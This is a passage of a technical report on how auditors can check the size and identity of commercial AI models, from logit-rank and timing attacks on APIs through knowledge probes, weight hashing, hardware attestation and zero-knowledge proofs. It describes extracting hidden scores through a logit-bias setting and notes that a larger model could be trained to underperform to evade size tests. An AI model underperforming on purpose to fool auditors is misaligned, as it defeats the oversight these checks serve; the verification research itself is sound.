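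A checker who sees only the scores can collect lists of them from many prompts and count how many lists are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This count is the rank of the matrix of scores. It cannot exceed d, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals d. Log probabilities work almost as well, because they differ from the scores only by a constant for each prompt, which adds at most one to the rank.

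Two groups applied this argument to commercial models in 2024. Endpoints then offered a "logit bias", a setting that let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, describe how one group, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, used it to recover scores that the endpoint did not report. They lowered the score of a token t by 1 and recorded how the log probability of the most likely token moved from y to y′. The probability of t is then

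p(t) = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Repeating this for every token gives the complete list for one prompt.

The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, collected nearly 6,000 such lists from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). The rank levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. The group treated this as an upper limit on the model's width because corrupted lists add to the rank. For example, 504 corrupted lists would make a model of width 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600. Open models of width 4,096 commonly have 7 to 10 billion parameters, but the group warned that GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it was a mixture of experts.

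With this kind of access and clean data, an auditor could have detected small changes in a model's width, such as an increase from 4,096 to 4,224. That change adds 3% to the width and, at the same depth, about 6% to the number of parameters. But most commercial providers then restricted the logit bias and the lists of top candidates, perhaps in response to these papers, and both methods stopped working on their endpoints.

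### Measuring width and depth today

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for these stricter conditions. It uses only the response time and the log probability of the token that the endpoint returned. Without a logit bias, the checker sees a token's score only when the model picks that token. NightVision therefore uses prompts that make the model's choice nearly random, such as five characters drawn from Arabic, Braille or emoji, and sets the temperature to 2. It sends 20,000 prompts up to a million times each, keeps a set of tokens that all the retained prompts have produced, and estimates the rank of the resulting table. Rounding errors add noise, so the checker has to judge where the real pattern ends.

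On 32 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, which Ellis and colleagues suspect came from having too few samples. For Llama-3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096, even the largest budget limited the search to widths below 3,100. An auditor who stops too early will therefore tend to underestimate the width and may miss growth.

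A typical model needed about 400 billion tokens, or roughly 10 billion requests. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. At 1,000 requests a second, it would take almost four months, long enough for a provider to replace the model partway through. Most endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter also return no log probabilities, so this part of NightVision could not run on them.

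The second part of NightVision estimates depth from response time and is much cheaper, at about 10 million tokens. The checker sends long inputs and asks for a single token of output. Most of the time then goes on relating each token of the input to the others, and this work grows with the square of the input's length ℓ:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Here T is the response time and L is the number of layers. The constants α and β come from timing open models of known design. With an estimate of d and several timings, the checker can solve for L. For a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with the same proportions as Llama-3 8B, the formula that Ellis and colleagues use for the total number of parameters comes to about

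P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1 8B has V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, which gives 8.03 billion, the correct figure.

For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the researchers supplied the true width. When they used NightVision's own estimate of the width, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. For smaller models, the error was often over 100%. With errors this large, an auditor could not reliably tell a model from one twice its size. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models on hardware they controlled, whereas a commercial endpoint adds queues, shared servers and hardware changes.

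### Growth that leaves the width unchanged

Even a perfect measurement of rank would miss many upgrades, because a developer can enlarge a model without widening it. Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B both have a width of 2,048, but the second has almost 18 times as many parameters because it has 48 layers instead of 28 and each layer contains 128 experts.

Timing may reveal extra layers, but extra experts are harder to detect. OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, two open models from the research institute Ai2, have the same width and number of layers. The first has 1.5 billion parameters and the second 6.9 billion. Since NightVision's timing equation contains only width, number of layers and input length, it predicts the same response time for both.

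The formula for total parameters has the same weakness. With its default proportions, it gives 3.2 billion for Qwen3 30B-A3B, about a tenth of the true figure. Ellis and colleagues took a model's real proportions from its published specification where they could, but an auditor looking for a secret upgrade would not have one. A developer could also evade the test without meaning to, because adding experts is an ordinary way to build a larger model while limiting the computation per token.

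### Speed and price

Analysts have long estimated the size of closed models from how fast they generate text and what providers charge for it. Models with more parameters need more memory and calculation, which take time and money, so an analyst can assume a type of hardware and work backwards to a parameter count. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two, because hardware, quantization, serving software and the number of requests handled together all affect the result. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) also considers them unreliable, because they depend heavily on assumptions about a provider's hardware and pricing.

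Quantization alone can hide a doubling of a model's parameter count, because a model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills 100 gigabytes, and so does one with 200 billion at 4 bits. In a mixture of experts, speed depends mostly on the parameters used for each token, which can be a small fraction of the total. Prices can even move in the opposite direction from size. An analyst relying on DeepSeek's price cut on the move to V4.1-Flash would have wrongly concluded that the model had shrunk.

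### How many facts a model holds

Li tries to avoid these problems by measuring what a model knows. Reasoning skills can improve without extra parameters, but nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum from general principles, so a model that answers from memory must have stored it. Experiments that Li cites suggest that a parameter can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If a model knows F facts of b bits each, and each parameter holds at most c bits, the number of parameters N must satisfy

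N ≥ Fb / c

A founding year that could fall anywhere in a range of 500 years takes about 9 bits to store, since 2⁹ = 512. Storing 10 billion such facts would take 90 billion bits. A model would need at least 22.5 billion parameters to hold them at 4 bits per parameter, or at least 45 billion at 2 bits per parameter.

But nobody can ask a model 10 billion questions. Li's test has 1,400, and at 9 bits each the answers would fit into a few thousand parameters, so the strict bound is useless here. Li's estimates instead depend on calibrating the test on open models of known size. Li finds how the share of correct answers rises with size in these models and uses this relationship to estimate the size of others.

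The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model gets right. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li assigned the questions to tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The facts come mainly from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications. For questions about a scientist, the model has to name both the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, because the field alone is easy to guess.

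Another language model marks the answers, and the overall score A is the average share of correct answers across the tiers. On 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted the line

A = 0.159 log₁₀N + 0.242

with N in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and a doubling adds 4.8. The fit has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. This sounds more precise than it is, because the largest model in the sample is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. When Li left each model out of the calibration in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the truth and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

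For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted the score better (R² of 0.67) than the number used for each token (0.41). This is an advantage over the rank test, because adding experts should add knowledge even if the width stays the same.

The estimates for closed models have been much less stable than the fit suggests. The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code and found two faults. Li's code subtracted points for wrong answers but, contrary to what the paper said, raised negative tier scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and flattened the fitted line, so a high score implied a far larger model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both faults cut the largest estimates from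 around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC still consider the basic idea sound, but an auditor would have to settle on the questions and the scoring rule before seeing any results.

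### What a threefold band can catch

Suppose a provider declares a model with 100 billion parameters. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would report a violation only if the estimate exceeded 320 billion, the top of the 90% band. The table shows how often the estimate would exceed that threshold for models of different true sizes, assuming the errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

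| True number of parameters | Score predicted by Li's line | Chance of a reported violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion, as declared | 56.0% | 5% |
| 200 billion | 60.8% | 25% |
| 300 billion | 63.6% | 46% |
| 500 billion | 67.1% | 74% |
| 1,000 billion | 71.9% | 95% |

A model twice the declared size would pass three times out of four, while one ten times the declared size would almost always fail. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help much, because most of the error comes from differences in how developers train their models. A model trained on unusually rich data will look larger than it is, however many questions the auditor asks.

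The band is probably even wider for the largest models. Li had only a couple of open models with more than a trillion parameters for calibration, so estimates above that size extrapolate the line beyond nearly all the data.

### Memorised texts

Nikolić measures memory differently, by asking models to continue famous texts. The test uses 37 works that almost every developer's training data should contain, including the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. The checker gives the model a fragment of between 4 and 24 words and asks for the next word. The checker uses 100 fragments of each of six lengths from every text, and phrases each request in five ways. With four obscure texts added for comparison, the test has 123,000 prompts, but they are so short that the whole test uses only a few million tokens.

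The result for each model is a profile of 444 accuracy figures. Nikolić combines them into one index, z, using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. For 19 dense models, the best fit between this index and size in billions of parameters was

N ≈ 41.18 exp(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. On this evidence, the estimate for a model declared at 100 billion parameters should fall between 50 and 200 billion, and the estimate for a 400 billion model should be at least 200 billion. The test would therefore catch a fourfold increase but could miss a doubling. That is better than Li's test, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

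The result is much weaker for mixtures of experts, because each prediction uses only some of the weights, so Nikolić reports only a lower bound for them. The bound is the greater of half the estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly outperforms. It was valid for all 16 open mixtures of experts in the study, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters and its lower bound was 111 billion, so a provider could declare such a model as having 120 billion parameters and pass this check.

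The two memory tests can also give very different figures for the same closed model. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, while Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. Both could be right, but together they would not help an auditor enforce a limit of 500 billion.

### Measuring the same endpoint twice

An auditor has an easier task if they measure an endpoint when the provider declares its model and again later. Much of the error in a single estimate comes from the developer's choice of data and training methods. If these stay the same, that error should affect both measurements equally and largely cancel out.

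Nikolić's figures offer some support for this. The study includes four pairs of mixtures of experts in which one developer released two sizes of the same generation. The estimates of their absolute sizes are poor, but the larger model always has the higher estimate, and the estimated growth is roughly right:

| Smaller and larger model | True sizes, in billions | Estimated sizes, in billions | True growth | Estimated growth |
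|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 300B and 424B | 300, 424 | 89, 141 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 397B | 122, 397 | 64, 156 | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.5 | 106, 355 | 47, 234 | 3.3 times | 5.0 times |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109, 400 | 37, 118 | 3.7 times | 3.2 times |

Nikolić also developed a direct test of which of two models is larger. It averages the difference in the models' accuracy on each text, then applies a permutation test that randomly reverses the signs of these averages. Each text counts as one piece of evidence, because a model that knows one passage of a book well probably knows others. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the 19 dense models, about 91% of the test's findings that one model was larger were correct, and the test detected 87% of the cases in which one was larger. An auditor could run the same test on an endpoint's old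 and new answers.

Li's test might also catch a doubling this way, although Li asked each question only once and did not measure how much a score varies between runs. Even if every answer to the 1,311 remaining questions were as random as a coin toss, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would then detect the 4.8-point rise from a doubling about four times in five. Real answers repeat much more consistently than coin tosses, so the noise should be smaller.

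However, a developer that replaces a model rarely keeps everything else the same. When Anthropic moved from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the score on Li's test fell from 54.3% to 47.1%, which on Li's line corresponds to a drop from about 78 billion to 28 billion parameters. Nikolić's lower bound for the same two models rose from 35 billion to 49 billion. Anthropic does not publish either model's size, so we don't know which test is closer to the truth, but two auditors who each used only one of the tests could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model had grown.

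### Refusals, reasoning and search

Li's scores probably fell because newer Claude models more often decline to answer when they are unsure. Li counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a cautious model looks small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. On Li's line, the difference in overall scores corresponds to a 22-fold reduction in size, which is hardly plausible for a successor.

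Subtracting points for wrong answers makes cautious models look larger, but the estimate then depends on the size of the penalty. When Li raised the penalty from zero to two points per wrong answer, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

Extended reasoning before an answer also affects the score. Li tested 30 models with and without it, and the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. The largest gain, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, exceeded what a tenfold increase in parameters would normally produce. Nikolić's test requires reasoning to be off, so it cannot be used on models that always reason. Search tools can also raise the score, because a model that can look up a fact does not need to have stored it. Li doubts that the tested endpoints were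 using search, because no model answered more than about 28% of the hardest questions. But if a provider added search later, an unchanged model would appear to have grown.

A provider could easily hide growth by training the larger model to decline obscure questions or misquote famous books, and could even give copyright as the reason. Nikolić assumes that providers do not do this and does not claim that the test would withstand it. These methods are therefore better at exposing an oversized model than at clearing a suspected one. A model that correctly recalls far more than others of its declared size has probably grown or gained access to a search tool, but a low score may come from either a small model or a large one trained to underperform.

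### Changes that leave the count alone

All of these methods miss upgrades that do not add parameters, such as DeepSeek's retraining of V4-Flash in July 2026, and so would an exact count from the weight files. Li's scores suggest that most of OpenAI's "Pro" models are upgrades of this kind. The Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offers for harder problems, scored only 0.8 to 1.2 points above the standard versions.

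Shared mistakes on Li's questions can sometimes help to tell a retrained model from a new one. For each pair of models, Li looked at which of the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers both had answered wrongly. Models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer, and the median rate of agreement was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong, which suggests that they use the same underlying weights. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 agreed on 89%, and Anthropic describes the second as a further-trained version of the first. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did not agree on any of the questions they both got wrong.

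If an endpoint's score rises while its characteristic mistakes remain, the auditor should suspect fine-tuning, a change in how readily the model answers, or added reasoning before suspecting that the model has grown. If the mistakes change completely, the provider has probably installed a new base model, which could be any size. These comparisons rest on small samples, with nine questions for Opus 4 and 4.1 and fifteen for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

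## The view that only evidence from inside the provider's machines will do

The provider controls everything that output tests and size estimates measure. It can recognise an auditor's questions and send them to the declared model, stop reporting log probabilities, or train a larger model to decline obscure questions. Some researchers therefore want evidence about the weights loaded on the provider's servers.

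Cai, Shi and colleagues argue for this view in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), after testing the main outside methods against providers that try to evade them. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure hardware instead. They were concerned with providers substituting cheaper models, but evidence about the weights detects upgrades equally well, because a stronger model's weight file will not have the declared model's hash.

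### Counting and hashing the file

A checker who has the weight file can find the parameter count exactly. The file stores the weights as arrays and records each array's dimensions. An array with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67,108,864 weights, and adding up the counts for all the arrays gives the total. This takes seconds and needs no calibration.

Once the checker has read the number format, the file size gives a rough cross-check on the parameter count. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters fill about 140 gigabytes.

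The checker computes the file's hash to find out whether the file has changed. A standard function such as SHA-256 reduces the 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor can record the 32 bytes on the day of an evaluation and compare them with a new hash years later. In the terms used for the statistical tests, the false-alarm rate is zero and the power is practically 100% for any alteration.

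However, a provider could show the auditor the declared file and run a different one. The methods below are meant to check that the answers customers receive come from the declared file.

### Signing a model

Model signing covers the first part of that path, from publication to loading. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and check whether the signed hash matches the hash of their own copy.

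In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose also signing claims about how the developer made the model, including the datasets, the training code, the software versions, the type of hardware, and when training began and ended. Each signed claim includes the file's hash, so nobody can attach it to another file with the same name. Before a model reaches an organisation's servers, an automatic gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. This position paper describes planned experiments but reports no completed ones.

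A signature proves who made a claim but does not show that the claim is true, so a developer that understated its training could still sign the false figure. Tan and colleagues also point out that checking a file's integrity cannot rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

Signing also doesn't guarantee that the weights loaded are the ones that were verified. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on secure hardware, notes that someone who controls the host computer could alter the disk after the software verifies the signature but before it loads the weights. Remote customers also have only the provider's word that anyone checked the signature.

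### Attestation, step by step

Tinfoil published a design in February 2026 meant to close both gaps. Tinfoil is a vendor promoting its own service, but the software, Modelwrap, is open source and uses standard components.

The design depends on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what happens inside. When an enclave starts, the hardware measures the software it is loading, which means that it computes hashes of it, and signs the result. This signed statement is an attestation. An ordinary attestation does not cover the model, because the server reads the weights from disk only after start-up. Modelwrap brings them in as follows:

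1. It packages the model's files into a read-only disk image, splits the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. It then hashes these hashes in groups of 128, hashes the results in the same way, and continues until a single root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, which takes four rounds of grouping. Changing any bit of the model changes the root hash.
2. The provider puts the root hash into the command that starts the enclave's operating system. The hardware includes this command in its measurement, so a different root hash produces a different measurement.
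3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
4. When the inference server reads the weights, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result does not match the root hash, the server gets an error instead of the data.
5. The customer's software obtains the attestation, checks the signature, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

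The hardware checks the weights only indirectly, by certifying a system that will not read any others from that disk. Android phones have protected their system files in the same way since 2013.

If the weights are public, anyone can download them, run Modelwrap and check that the root hash is correct. If they are private, customers can still compare the root hash with last month's to see whether the stored weights have changed, without learning anything else about them.

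The root hash does not reveal the model's size or abilities, but an evaluator could supply that information by testing the model on an attested server and recording the root hash. The evaluator's certificate would then be "bound" to those weights, in Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, and customers could check for themselves that it still applied. An evaluator working inside the company could also count the parameters and publish the count with the hash.

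The running overhead is low. According to Tinfoil, the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, and packaging the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but the checks stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 and found that the GPU's secure mode reduced output by 15% for a single request but by only 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at once. The second figure is more relevant because commercial servers usually handle many requests together.

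### Whom the customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the company that made the chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Researchers have broken several generations of such hardware, in some cases extracting the keys that sign attestations. The risk is greater here than in most settings because the provider under suspicion may have the machines in its own building.

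Someone also has to read the software that the hardware measures. The read-only disk prevents anyone from replacing the stored weights, but a program could still change the copy in the GPU's memory, or download a small LoRA file and add it to the model. An attestation identifies the program that started but does not show whether it contains training code, so an auditor would have to inspect the program to confirm a provider's promise that its model does not learn from its own output. Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software would need to be at least partly open source. Providers of closed models may be reluctant to publish it, but they could show it to an auditor in confidence.

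A single attestation also describes only one machine at one time. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes keeping attestations and code changes in public logs, so that an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day.

Not every provider could adopt this soon, because it requires particular chips, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Song says it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some of the largest providers use. Interest is growing, however. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which uses the same kind of hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar work with the security company Pattern Labs. The stated purposes of that work are to keep customers' data private and to protect the model's weights from theft.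 The same equipment could also be used to show customers which weights are running.

### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

A checker with a trusted copy of the model can rerun a prompt and compare the answers instead of relying on secure hardware, but an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though the software always picked the most probable token. Rounding differences between runs occasionally changed which token was most probable. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling adds far more variation.

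Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation by giving the provider and the checker the same random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random numbers. Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each logit ℓᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and picking the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If the random numbers gᵢ are Gumbel noise, this method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. When the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same gᵢ, so the checker can work out which token the provider should have returned.

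Suppose the temperature is 1 and the two leading tokens are "blue" and "grey". The trusted copy gives them logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and the shared seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the answer should be "grey". If the provider has retrained the model and its logits are now 2.6 and 1.4, its totals are 2.7 and 2.3 and it returns "blue". The checker records how far the returned token falls short of the predicted one according to the trusted copy:

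δ = z(predicted) − z(returned) = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3

When the tokens agree, δ is zero. The checker limits very large values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from servers known to be running the model correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider ran the model correctly, more than 98% of its tokens matched the prediction exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which was storing the model's intermediate results at 8 bits. On the 30-billion-parameter model, differences between two types of GPU hid the smallest faults that the researchers had introduced, but the method could detect these faults when the provider and the checker used the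 same hardware.

The experiments covered quantization, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not fine-tuned or larger models. A larger model would presumably diverge faster than a quantized copy, while a very light fine-tune might take many more tokens to detect.

This test would be hard for a provider to fool. Karvonen and colleagues showed that changing the temperature of a quantized model could defeat a simpler test based on how probable its tokens were on average, but not the test with a shared seed. To pass consistently, a provider has to return almost exactly the tokens the declared model would have returned. A developer could run a stronger model in the background, but customers would not benefit from it.

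In a second method from the paper, the provider also sends compressed samples of the model's internal calculations. This method needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but it shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with another model, run the finished text through the declared one, and send the samples from that run. A provider trying to save money would gain little from this, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But a developer hiding an upgrade may be willing to pay to run both models, so an auditor looking for upgrades should insist on the shared-seed test.

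Whoever performs the replay needs the model's weights. For an open model, that can be anyone with a suitable computer. At temperature zero the checker does not need a shared seed, although a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests at that setting. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with a copy, such as a regulator or an auditor with a secure facility, can perform the replay. That party also needs the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, because these affect every token that follows. An ordinary customer of a closed model therefore cannot use replay. A developer can use it to check its own servers or those of a cloud partner, but this does not help someone who suspects the developer.

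### Proving which model ran without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the weights and still convince outsiders. It is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes a commitment c, a short code that fixes the weights W without disclosing them. For a prompt x, a random seed s and an answer y, it then proves this statement:

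There are weights W such that Commit(W) = c and F(W, x, s) = y

Here F is the complete procedure for running the model. If the provider retrains the model, it cannot produce valid proofs for the new model's answers under the old commitment. The provider has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see that something has changed.

Checking such a proof can take much less work than running the model, for reasons that matrix multiplication illustrates. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a provider says that the product of matrices A and B is M. The checker can choose a random vector v and test whether

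A(Bv) = Mv

If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. If M is wrong, the check will miss the error only if the choice of v is unlucky. The chance of this is at most 1/p when the calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime p.

This simple check requires the checker to have the matrices. Modern proof systems apply similar random checks to data the provider has committed to, so the checker does not need the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2³¹ and draws the random numbers from larger sets, which reduces the chance of accepting a false proof to about 2⁻¹⁰³. Zero-knowledge systems also mask the values the provider reveals during these checks.

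The same technique could show that a model belongs to a declared class. The provider would add a condition to the statement, for example that W contains no more than 100 billion parameters. An auditor would then know that the model was within the limit without learning its actual size. Outside estimates, by comparison, often fail to detect that a model has doubled in size. Song's design similarly aims to hide a model's depth, width and use of experts while making upper limits on its size public, but in its present form it still reveals the rough dimensions of dense models.

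### How long a proof takes

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (November 2025) describes the computation they require as prohibitive. Its examples include zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to prepare and then 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the same system at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

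A year after *DiFR*, Anthropic and several collaborators released FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. Solberg's system, released the same month, handles longer texts on smaller models.

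| System | Model | Length of text | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2 7B | One inference | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

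Proofs still take far more computing than ordinary answers. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. That is too much for a provider to prove every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. At an overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's computing. The provider would have to commit to its replies before it learned which ones the auditor had chosen. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

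The two newest systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, who has a competing system, FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, the most probable one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and does not check random sampling. Sable covers every token of a reply, including the sampling and where the reply ends. But it is not a zero-knowledge system, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits open models, or an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights. No system in the table can yet prove that a closed model with hundreds of billions of parameters sampled every token of a long reply correctly.

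Both systems also require exact arithmetic. Commercial servers use floating-point numbers, which they round differently from one run to the next, so each system proves statements about a whole-number version of the model. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, the most probable token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg gives mismatches of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of texts. These differences may not matter much to customers, since Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the proofs apply only if the provider serves the whole-number version. Song objects that an honest provider that serves the original will sometimes be unable to prove its own answers.

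Song's alternative is to leave the commercial software unchanged and check randomly chosen parts of each calculation, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong and the proof covers k random parts, the chance of missing every wrong part is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have almost no chance of success. The guarantee applies only above the threshold, so at the default of one half, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A lower threshold requires more samples and a longer proof. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is much further from practical use on large models than FlashProve.

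*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that requires less computation than proving the whole calculation but gives weaker evidence, because it checks only one path through the network. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along that path, which the checker verifies in about 12 milliseconds. The provider also has to disclose the weights along the path.

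Similar methods may eventually cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training and tests it on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, and proving a 512-token challenge took up to 131 seconds. With a mature version, a developer could show that a new model came from the declared one through a stated amount of fine-tuning, which a hash cannot show.

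### Exact evidence and its price

A hash detects every change to a model's weights but does not show what caused the change, how large it was or whether it matters. DeepSeek's retraining of V4-Flash in July 2026 gave the model a completely new hash, but a single training step on one conversation would have done the same.

An auditor who relied on hashes alone would therefore have to treat every new hash as a new model. For GPT-4o in ChatGPT, this would have meant five new audits in about a year. A more workable rule would require the provider to register each new hash with an explanation, so that the auditor knew when the weights had changed. The auditor would then run output tests or benchmarks to see how the model's behaviour had changed and decide whether the certificate still applied.

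Where only the model's size matters, an exact parameter count, or a proof that the count is below a limit, would avoid this work.

Unlike outside tests, every method in this section also needs the provider's cooperation when the model is closed. The provider must hand over the file, run its service on supported hardware and publish the measurements, share the weights and random seeds with a checker, or pay for the proofs. Cai and colleagues, who favour secure hardware, consider adoption by providers the main obstacle.

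As long as cooperation is voluntary, a refusal reveals little, because an honest provider may want to avoid the expense, or its chips may not support attestation. If a law or contract required the evidence, refusing to provide it would itself be a breach. Anthropic suggests that its proofs could become part of a toolkit for checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" (limits on how fast companies develop AI). Even under such a rule, the evidence would cover only the machines and replies that the provider submitted for checking, not copies of the model running elsewhere.

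## The view that training compute and capability should be declared instead

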